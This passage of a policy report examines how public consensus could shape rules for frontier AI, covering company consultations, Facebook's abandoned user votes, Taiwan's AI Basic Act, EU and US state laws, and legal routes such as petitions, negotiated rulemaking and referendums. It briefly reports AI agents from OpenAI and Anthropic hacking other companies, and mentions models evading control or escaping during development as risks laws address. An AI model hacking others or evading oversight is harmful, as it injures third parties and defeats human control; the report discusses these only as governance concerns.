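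Inviting experts is useful, because a vote on short statements probably wouldn't have produced that idea. But Anthropic chose the guests and promises only that the conversations "might inform" the constitution. There is no vote, so the company has no public result to accept or refuse.

### How OpenAI used a survey to revise its rules

In August 2025 OpenAI announced changes to its Model Spec after consulting about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each person read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, without seeing the rules in the Model Spec.

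OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, as its list of limitations suggests, random rankings would match half the time, so 80 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The model was also trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

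Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

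OpenAI made the final decisions in an internal review. It adopted some proposals for the next release of the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected others as wrong in principle or impractical. This is the most direct case of public disagreement changing a frontier developer's rules, although OpenAI did not ask participants whether they approved of the final wording. The company also warned that public input was less likely to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy, which override requests from users and business customers.

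OpenAI did more than many governments by publishing the participants' answers and describing what it had rejected as well as what it had adopted. The company had no legal duty to give this reasoned answer, and it could stop whenever it liked. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of several "public feedback mechanisms", a term that commits the company only to listening.

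### When Facebook promised to obey its users

Facebook went further than either AI company. In February 2009 it announced that users could vote on the documents governing the site. Facebook (2009) promised that a result would be binding if more than 30 per cent of all active registered users voted, but no vote came close to that threshold.

| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Turnout | Outcome |
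|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, new governing documents | More than 600,000 | About 60 million | 0.3% | Facebook adopted the documents, as most voters wanted |
| June 2012, revised documents | 342,632 | About 270 million | 0.04% | Facebook disregarded the result |
| December 2012, changes including an end to voting | 668,872 | About 300 million | 0.07% | Facebook adopted the changes, which 88% of voters opposed |

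The figures for the first vote come from ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, which also reported that Facebook would consider lowering the turnout threshold. The threshold was still 30 per cent three years later. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) gives the result of the second vote.

The rules for starting a vote made the problem worse. After the first vote, Facebook had to hold another only if a proposal drew more than 7,000 substantive comments. *A Democracy called Facebook?* counts eleven proposed changes in about three years, two of which passed that mark. As the site grew from 200 million users to a billion, forcing a vote became easier because the number of comments required stayed the same, but winning one became harder because the number of voters required grew with the site.

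In November 2012 Facebook proposed to end voting. It argued that the trigger for votes had encouraged "the quantity of comments over their quality", as quoted in an objection by Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group. Users forced a final vote, and 589,141 of them voted to keep the existing rules. Schrage (2012), writing for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote*, replied that less than 1 per cent of users had taken part, despite emails and notices in their news feeds. The result was therefore advisory, and Facebook abolished voting. Schrage credited users' comments and talks with regulators for clearer wording on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies.

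Facebook could reasonably argue for some kind of threshold, because the 589,141 objectors were self-selected and made up about 0.06 per cent of the people the rules would affect. But the threshold required about 450 times that many voters, which left the company free to do as it wished and so gave the other users no real protection either. *Your voice your vote*, an Oxford Internet Institute commentary written during the June 2012 vote, argued that Facebook had designed the process to fail.

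Facebook could have designed the vote better by inviting a random sample of users to study the changes and agreeing to accept the majority's decision. If most of those invited had replied, 2,000 people would have been enough to estimate opinion among all users to within about two percentage points. Facebook would then have had to accept the result even if it disliked it, which the 30 per cent rule never required.

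### The case for advice and the charge of borrowed legitimacy

OpenAI's best argument for keeping the decision to itself is that people who judge single answers can't see what happens when a model gives millions of them. A participant may see no harm in a persuasive political message written for one reader, but allowing such messages could let somebody manipulate voters on a large scale. OpenAI also points out that participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence. A binding vote on such questions could commit the company to a rule that the voters would regret.

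It is also unclear whose vote should be binding. Anthropic's participants were all Americans, and OpenAI's sample was small and limited to people who read English, while both companies serve users around the world. Few people in Kenya or Japan would accept that a thousand Americans should settle how an AI speaks to them. Letting the company decide does not solve this problem because, as Abiri observes, a team in San Francisco determined the values of Claude, which operates in dozens of countries.

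Abiri, a law professor, accepts that Anthropic acted in good faith and thought carefully about its constitution, but objects that publishing a document doesn't make its writers accountable to the people it affects. Abiri adds that a long, thoughtful text may even do some harm by making open political questions look settled. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* makes a related complaint about the whole field, including OpenAI's grants. Its survey of such efforts found very little follow-through. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, asked whether outsiders who examine Claude's constitution would ever have real authority to amend it.

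OpenAI lists "increasing legitimacy behind how we shape how models behave" as a key goal of its survey, which gives some support to the charge that companies gain legitimacy without giving up power. A sponsor can gain trust before it has changed anything, as Taiwan's digital ministry did during its assembly in March 2024. The consultations aren't necessarily a pretence, since OpenAI changed some rules and Anthropic added a principle. But neither company has identified a burdensome change that it opposed and made anyway because the public asked for it.

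The companies' arguments justify having experts review the public's proposals, but not making the company the only reviewer or leaving every decision to it. OpenAI could pick a few default settings for which it considers several options safe, let a random sample of the public choose among them after hearing the arguments, and promise in advance to adopt the result. That would give the public a real decision without risking a harmful rule. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging such steps, which would help outsiders distinguish a company that shares decisions from one that only collects opinions.

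### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

A government can turn a public consensus into law for every developer in its territory, which no company's consultation can do. Taiwan had an obvious opportunity to do this with its AI Basic Act. In December 2023, vTaiwan expected to engage with the bill in 2024. The National Science and Technology Council, the government body responsible for the bill, opened a public consultation on 15 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act including design requirement enters into force*, and was processing the responses by 13 September.

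vTaiwan did take part, through its workshop on AI regulation that December, but by then the official consultation had been over for three months. Parliament did not vote for another year, so there was still time to use the results. It passed the Act on 23 December 2025, and the law took effect on 14 January 2026. Stanford FSI's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* counts only 20 clauses.

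The Act sets out seven principles: sustainability and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and accountability. The workshop discussed some of the same subjects, such as developers' accountability and the disclosure of algorithms. This overlap does not show that the workshop influenced the Act, because almost any set of AI principles would mention accountability and transparency.

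The labelling of AI-made content is a better candidate for a clause that came from public deliberation. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, lists "appropriate disclosure or labeling" among the measures that the government will strengthen. Participants in the March 2024 assembly strongly supported such labels four months before the council published its proposal for comment. But the idea could have come from the anti-fraud law's rule on deepfake advertisements. No clause of the Act is documented as having come from a public deliberation.

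The recorded dispute in parliament was over which officials would have power, a question neither the workshop nor the assembly had asked the public. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025), the opposition parties used their majority to name the science council as the authority in charge. The ruling party objected that basic laws traditionally do not name one.

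The Act does very little to bind developers. Li and Hsiung write in *AI Watch*, a guide from the law firm White & Case, that it "does not impose any obligations on the private sector". However, Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists one provision as a design requirement for those who provide or use AI products. News coverage can also make the law seem stricter, such as Focus Taiwan's report that AI applications must not harm people's lives, freedom or property. But the digital ministry's summary addresses the seven principles to the government, and Focus Taiwan found no provisions for enforcing them.

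The AI Basic Act is a law, but it mostly sets out what the government should promote and consider. A frontier developer that ignored its seven principles would face much less legal risk in Taiwan than an advertising platform that left a scam online for two days. The government wrote the anti-fraud law to address a specific harm and gave officials deadlines and fines to enforce it. The AI Basic Act covers a much wider subject and leaves those details for later.

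Binding duties could still follow. The digital ministry plans to classify AI risks and help other authorities write rules for their own sectors. Those rules will have to settle which systems count as risky and what their developers must do, so a public consultation would have specific decisions to influence. For now, the Act gives the main advisory role to a national AI strategy committee, which the premier chairs and which must meet at least once a year. The cabinet announced in May 2026 that it would set up the committee (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee*, 2026). The law provides seats for scholars, industry representatives, heads of agencies and local government leaders, but Focus Taiwan's article lists none for citizens chosen by lot.

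## Legal routes from public consensus to rules on frontier AI

As of December 2026, the laws written specifically for frontier developers come from the European Union and three American states. Legislators, officials, experts, companies and advocacy groups shaped these laws, none of which reserves a decision for ordinary citizens. A public consensus would need another route into the rules. A statute could require a regulator to respond to it, an agency could commit in advance to proposing it as a rule, or the drafters of an official code could adopt it. Voters could also enact it themselves, or a company could accept it in its charter or a contract. Only a popular vote takes the final decision away from officials and companies, and of the four jurisdictions, only California lets citizens put such a law on the ballot.

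### The current rules and who wrote them

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Providers must document each model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

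For the first year the European Commission could not fine anyone for a breach. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first test of these powers concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked other companies. The Commission's AI Office has opened an inquiry, but some lawyers dispute that the AI Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

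The three state laws follow one template. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first and has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help from the model with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime the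 model carries out unsupervised, or a model that evades control.

The text of California's SB 53 came from experts and advocates. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened a working group on frontier models. SB 53 was intended to implement the group's report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. A later California Legislature analysis lists the advocacy organisations Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources.

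In New York, the decisive drafting took place after the legislature had voted. Lawmakers passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on changes with them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul as complaining that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement text, which she signed in March 2026, took its thresholds and much of its wording from California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the dates. If the June text had included provisions based on a public consensus, the negotiators could have removed them without another public discussion.

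Illinois went further. According to Digital Policy Alert, a Senate amendment replaced the entire introduced bill, and the Senate passed the amended version on 21 May 2026. The General Assembly finished work on it eight days later. Comments on the original bill therefore addressed a different text. The new version also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers, which the other two states do not. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in the country.

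There is no comparable federal statute. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) covers both events and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The Commerce Department's action shows that a government can use existing powers to bind a frontier developer within days, without consulting the public.

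| Rule | Maximum fine | Who wrote the detail | Formal part for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | EU legislators, then experts who drafted a code | Organisations and experts could apply to join the drafting |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Legislators, drawing on an expert group and three advocacy groups | People may report incidents |
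| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Legislators, then the governor and legislators together | People may report incidents and comment on later regulations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Legislators, in an amendment that replaced the bill | People may report incidents |
| Federal framework and export controls | None for the framework | The administration | None on record |

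The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets members of the public report incidents, but the new oversight office only "may" review their reports, whereas it "shall" review reports from developers. Each transparency report must give people a way to contact the developer, but the developer has no duty to reply. California's law requires officials to consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies only when recommending changes to the definitions that determine who is covered.

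Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, point out that an official can have a duty without any member of the public having a right to insist on it. In North Carolina, for instance, a state framework tells agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues therefore ask of any measure where a person can complain and who has the authority to put things right. They studied governments' own use of AI, but the same questions apply to laws on developers.

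### Five routes compared

The table applies these questions to the five routes. It assumes that the public has already agreed on something specific enough to write down.

| Route | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | How it can come undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty to respond | The authority, to give reasons | Petitioners, if they can go to court | The authority refuses with adequate reasons, or the legislature repeals the duty |
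| Agency's promise to propose what a panel agrees | The agency, politically | Usually nobody in court | New leadership, objections during public comment, or a change of mind |
| Code drafted with outsiders | Companies that sign, and others through the parent law | The regulator | Later drafts drop the point, or a company declines to sign |
| Popular vote | Whoever the resulting law covers | The authority the law names | Another vote, a court ruling or a higher law |
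| Company charter or contract | The company | Shareholders, or the other party to the contract | The company amends the charter, or the contract expires |

### A statutory duty to respond

Administrative directions require Taiwan's agencies to reply to popular petitions on Join, the country's petition platform. EU treaties and legislation place a similar duty on the European Commission. If a million citizens from at least seven member states sign a European Citizens' Initiative, the Commission must explain within six months what it will do and why. An initiative called One of Us asked for a ban on funding research and other activities that destroy human embryos. The Commission declined to propose the ban in 2014, and the organisers sued. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could still decide whether to propose a law, and that judges would check its reasons only for serious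 faults.

American courts have sometimes given a duty to respond more force. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, partly because it thought regulation would interfere with the president's other climate policies. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act did not allow the agency to refuse for that reason. The Act required the agency to regulate pollutants that in its judgement endanger the public, so it had to decide whether greenhouse gases did. In 2009 it concluded that they did, and it issued the first standards in 2010.

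The petitioners won because the statute defined what counted as a good reason for refusing. A new president had also taken office by 2009, so the standards cannot be attributed to the ruling alone. But a duty to respond is evidently much stronger when paired with a duty to act under stated conditions. The state laws on frontier AI do not state conditions under which new rules must be made. New York's office "may consider" further publication requirements, so a petitioner would struggle to persuade a court that a refusal was unlawful.

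### A promise to propose what a panel agrees

The United States has tried this route, called negotiated rulemaking, since the 1980s, and Congress gave it a statutory basis in 1990. An agency that plans a regulation invites representatives of the affected interests to join a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, and agree on a text. Agreement means that nobody dissents, unless the committee chooses another definition. Before the negotiations start, the agency considers whether it will base its proposed rule on the agreed text, as far as its legal obligations allow. After they end, it publishes its proposal for public comment as usual.

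In *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled that companies could not enforce an agency's promise to follow a consensus. In the early 1990s an Education Department official had told companies that serviced student loans that the department would follow any consensus unless it had compelling reasons not to. The department later departed from what the companies believed they had agreed. The court reasoned that enforcing the promise would make the later public comments pointless, because the agency would already have committed itself. The judges also disliked an agency handing its authority to the companies it regulates. That objection would be weaker against a panel of citizens chosen by lot, but a binding promise would still make the public comments pointless.

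Cary Coglianese, a law professor, found in *Assessing Consensus* (1997) that negotiated rulemaking at the EPA saved little time and did not prevent lawsuits, as its supporters had expected it to. Negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about three years for the agency's other rules. Six of the twelve negotiated rules ended in court, compared with roughly a quarter to a third of ordinary EPA rules. Supporters had believed that four in five ordinary rules did so.

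Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If 35 per cent of ordinary rules end in court, six or more out of twelve would do so by chance about one time in five. Philip Harter, who helped devise the procedure, also objected that some of the suits were minor or concerned points outside the agreement. Still, the figures don't show the promised fall in litigation. Agencies can also choose easier subjects for negotiation, as Taiwanese ministries did for vTaiwan, so negotiated rules might be expected to draw fewer lawsuits anyway, which makes the lack of improvement more telling.

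French President Emmanuel Macron made a bolder promise in April 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. He said he would send the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. The organisers chose 150 members by lot. Over nine months the members heard experts, and lawyers helped them put their ideas into legal language. They delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron accepted all but three, and those he rejected included a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends.

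The government said it had carried out or begun about 100 of the proposals, at least in part. But in March 2021 Reporterre, an environmental news site, found that the government had taken up only about 10 per cent of them unchanged, weakened 37 per cent and rejected the rest. The members gave the government's handling of their work an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

Domestic flights show how both counts can be honest. The convention wanted to end flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours. The climate law of August 2021 bans them only where the train takes less than two and a half hours, which exempts most of the routes the citizens had in mind. The law kept the convention's principle but used the government's threshold, which determines how many flights stop, so a government can count the proposal as adopted and a critic can count it as gutted.

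The French case is more encouraging than the number of proposals adopted unchanged would suggest. Citizens chosen by lot put a ban on some domestic flights on the agenda, and the resulting law stopped flights that would otherwise have continued. The convention also produced detailed texts, which Pol.is is poorly suited to doing. But members could not go to court when the law set a rail-journey threshold an hour and a half shorter than the one they had proposed, because Macron's promise to them was political and parliament was never a party to it.

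An AI regulator could make a narrower promise that it would be more likely to keep: to publish the panel's text unaltered as its proposed rule, next to any version the regulator preferred, and to explain every difference between the panel's text and the final rule. The regulator could still adopt its own version, but the comment stage would remain meaningful and everyone could see exactly where the public's wording had changed.

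### A code drafted with outsiders

The AI Act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. It invited organisations and people with relevant expertise to apply to take part, and did not select anyone by lot. Nearly 1,000 people took part, from AI developers and other companies, universities, civil-society groups and national governments. They commented on successive drafts and attended working groups, and the main developers had additional meetings with the chairs.

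The chairs published a first draft in November 2024, two more by March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks to consider, and the final code specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Civil-society groups objected to the change. It had some justification, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can also discriminate. But participants in Anthropic's public experiment had cared about bias, and nobody had to show that the public agreed with the narrower list.

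Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses is still bound by the Act and has to show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting its duties, while a signatory can use the code to do so.

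This gives the wording of a code more legal weight than a consultation report, even though the code is voluntary. If the drafters had adopted a sentence from a citizens' panel, the AI Office could have judged most of the leading developers by it. The Commission can also give a code general validity within the EU, or write common rules itself if it finds a code inadequate. Of the five routes, this one best suits technical detail, but it is also where citizens would most need help, because developers can send specialists to every meeting.

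A regulator could improve on the EU's process with little extra effort by giving a randomly selected panel a few questions that depend more on values than on engineering, such as which risks every developer must assess. The chairs would have to adopt the panel's answer or publish their reasons for departing from it. As in the French case, though, someone other than the panel would write the final text.

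### A popular vote

In California, citizens can put a statute on the ballot with about 550,000 valid signatures. If a majority of voters approve it, the legislature cannot amend or repeal it without voters' consent, unless the measure itself allows changes. Californians used this procedure in 2020 to strengthen the state's privacy law and create an agency to enforce it. The threat of a ballot vote can be enough to get legislators to act. In 2018 the campaigner Alastair Mactaggart withdrew an earlier privacy initiative on the day legislators passed a law on the same subject.

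Companies can use the same procedure. In 2020 Uber and other app companies spent about $200 million on a measure that let them treat their Californian drivers as contractors. It won 59 per cent of the vote, and the legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority. A measure's sponsors write its text, and voters can only accept or reject it.

This route is mostly unavailable elsewhere. New York has no statewide initiative, and Illinois allows one only for changes to the structure and procedures of its legislature. City rules cannot take its place. SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if a city or county adopted them in 2025 or later, so San Francisco voters could not use a city ordinance to bind OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters there, on this subject. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)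 explains that Illinois also reserves AI regulation to the state.

Taiwan's national referendums on nuclear power show two ways a popular majority can fail to change policy. In 2018 about 59 per cent of voters chose to repeal a clause that required all nuclear plants to stop by 2025. The clause was removed from the law, but the repeal did not oblige anyone to keep the plants running. The government continued its phase-out, and the last reactor closed in May 2025. In August 2025 about 4.3 million people voted to restart that reactor if the authorities found it safe, nearly three times as many as voted against. The proposal failed because the law required about 5 million votes in favour, a quarter of the electorate, which was still a lower threshold than Facebook had set for its user votes.

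Ireland has combined randomly selected assemblies with referendums. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 people recommended replacing the constitutional ban on abortion. In May 2018, 66 per cent of voters agreed, and parliament legalised abortion that December. The assembly's work probably helped politicians address a subject they had avoided, and the referendum gave the result more force than a minister's promise could. But in 2024 voters rejected two amendments, on family and care, by about 68 and 74 per cent. An assembly had recommended changes on both subjects, and the government had then chosen its own wording. A panel's agreement therefore does not guarantee public support, especially after officials have rewritten the text.

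### A company's charter or contract

A company can bind itself without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Either company could write into its charter that a citizens' panel decides certain questions. But the public would depend on investors to defend its rights. Only shareholders, generally those with at least 2 per cent of the shares, can sue to enforce the duty to weigh the public benefit, and the board and shareholders can amend the charter.

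A contract gives outsiders more power because, as parties to it, they can enforce it. After the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed a safety agreement with trade unions. It provided for independent inspections and binding arbitration. The unions took two brands to arbitration in The Hague, and both settled, one for $2.3 million. The agreement had a fixed term, so the unions had to negotiate a successor.

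The unions were organisations that could sign a contract, hire lawyers and pursue a claim for years. Participants in a Pol.is survey have no such organisation, so to use this route they would need a foundation or similar body to hold the contract for them. They would also need something to offer a company in return.

The state laws offer another route, which may be more useful. A large frontier developer must comply with its own published framework, and the Attorney General can fine it if it doesn't. A company that accepted a public panel's recommendation on catastrophic risk could write it into the framework, making its commitment enforceable. This would go further than OpenAI's revisions to its Model Spec or the principle that Anthropic took from its public experiment, since no regulator enforced either.

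The commitment would last only as long as the company wanted, because a developer can change its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the law, companies thus have something like a duty to respond to the public when they withdraw a commitment, but they can't be forced to make one.

### From a consensus statement to a New York rule

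Suppose a public panel agrees that developers must publish the results of dangerous-capability tests before they release a model. These tests check, for example, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. New York is a useful example because its RAISE Act already requires something close to this and lets a state office write further rules.

The office would first have to compare the statement with the existing law, phrase by phrase.

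| Part of the statement | What the RAISE Act already requires | What is missing | Who could probably add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Results" | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Methods, scores and the level that counts as dangerous | The office, by regulation |
| "Dangerous-capability tests" | Assessments that the developer's own framework calls for | A minimum set of tests | The legislature |
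| "Publish" | A report on the developer's website, with redactions | A limit on what the developer may black out | The legislature |
| "Before they release" | Publication before release or at the same time | Time for outsiders to read the results | The legislature |
| "A model" | New or substantially modified frontier models made available to others | Models that the company uses only internally | The legislature |

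A developer can satisfy the Act by publishing at the moment of release, although this would defeat the purpose of the statement if people wanted a chance to object. The developer may also redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would itself be dangerous. A panel's vote on the short statement would not have settled how much developers should be allowed to withhold.

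Models used only within a company are a harder problem. The Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company could use a dangerous model for its own research for months without publishing anything. The company must send the office summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential. If the panel was worried about a model escaping during development, "before they release" was the wrong wording.

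The office could then draft a regulation on the part it has authority over. The regulation might require a large developer to list, with each transparency report, every catastrophic-risk test it ran on the model, along with the method, the result and the threshold in its framework. The legal basis would be Section 1429 of the Act, which authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the law and says that it "may consider" additional publication requirements. A developer's lawyers would certainly argue that permission to consider a requirement is not permission to impose one, but this reading is strained because it would leave the provision with no effect.

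New York's general rulemaking law would require the office to publish the draft, take comments for at least 60 days, publish an assessment of those comments, and explain why it had rejected any significant alternatives. If the office had proposed a weaker text, the panel could use that duty by submitting its own text as an alternative. Developers could use it in the same way. The office would need staff to do all this, and it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

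A waiting period would be much riskier than a list of tests. If the office required publication 14 days before release, a developer could object that the legislature had expressly allowed publication "concurrently". In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a smoking regulation because a health council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature, and a judge could well treat the 14-day rule the same way. Asking the legislature for an amendment would be safer. From January 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that can recommend changes to the Act. The office could include the panel's point about timing there, though the legislature could ignore the recommendation.

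If the regulation survived, not publishing the list would probably count as failing to publish a document that the Act requires. The Attorney General could then seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer earning $10 million a day from a model would make enough to cover the maximum first fine in less than two and a half hours. The fine might still deter a company that wanted to avoid bad publicity or a dispute with its regulator. Under the EU's rules, a company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million.

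The Attorney General would also have to learn that something was missing. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a list of tests is complete, and they can't see redacted text. Illinois's audits could help, since the same companies will probably publish one report for all three states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the state Senate passed, lets auditors see the unredacted documents. They would be checking compliance with Illinois law, but they might also discover that a report is false or incomplete.

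Several government bodies could undo the rule later. The office could repeal it through the same procedure, and the legislature could narrow Section 1429. Congress could override state laws on frontier AI altogether, as the Trump administration wants. The panel's members could not veto any of these changes.

The people who had agreed on the rule also could not enforce it while it lasted, because the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation. If a developer published nothing and New York's Attorney General decided not to act, they could complain to the Attorney General's office, but it would not have to consider the complaint. The state does appear to be preparing to use its powers. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI enforcement on 17 November 2026.

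## What changes when the rules cover only a few companies

A New York rule on capability tests would apply to only a handful of developers, whereas vTaiwan's cases usually involved many parties, such as taxi drivers, alcohol merchants or people who work from home. Frontier developers are also rich and mostly American, and they know far more about their models than any regulator does. These differences make it harder to turn a public consensus into a rule. But regulators can also watch and fine a small number of companies more easily.

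### Why a few companies organise more easily than millions of people

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $200 million a year and would be worth $20 a year to each of 100 million people. The country as a whole would gain, because the annual benefit would be $2 billion and the annual cost $1 billion. Suppose also that a $5 million lobbying campaign would reduce the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points.

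A ten-point better chance of avoiding a $200 million cost is worth $20 million to one developer, enough to justify funding the whole campaign even if the other four contributed nothing. The same ten points are worth $2 to one citizen. A counter-campaign at the same price would be a bargain for citizens as a group, because it would protect $200 million of expected benefit. But if influence grows in proportion to spending, a person who gives $2 improves their own prospects by less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. If others pay and the rule passes, that person receives the full benefit even without giving. Most people therefore have good reason to give nothing, so the counter-campaign never starts.

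Tools like Pol.is let people give an opinion in a few minutes. Olson's collective action problem returns afterwards, when somebody has to spend months reading amendments and meeting legislators.

The example understates what ordinary people have at stake in frontier AI, since a catastrophe would harm each of them far more than losing $20 would. A larger stake does not remove the temptation to leave the work to others, but it helps explain why advocacy groups find donors and volunteers. Three such groups backed California's SB 53, so people with a widely shared interest can win.

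The developers are spending more on lobbying. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Meta spent more than any other large technology company in the quarter covered by Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

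| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |

These totals cover everything the companies lobby on, including data centres, so only part of the money concerned safety rules. The sums are also tiny for these companies. Anthropic's planned share listing could value it at $2 trillion, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A rule that cut this value by 0.001 per cent would cost shareholders $20 million, more than five times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in six months.

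Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund one that opposes strict state rules. Still, a public panel has no money to spend on either side.

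### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

A developer can also write the law it wants and take it to legislators. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main provisions. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them.

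The draft would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would probably have overridden New York's disclosure requirements, along with any rule that a public panel had helped to build on them.

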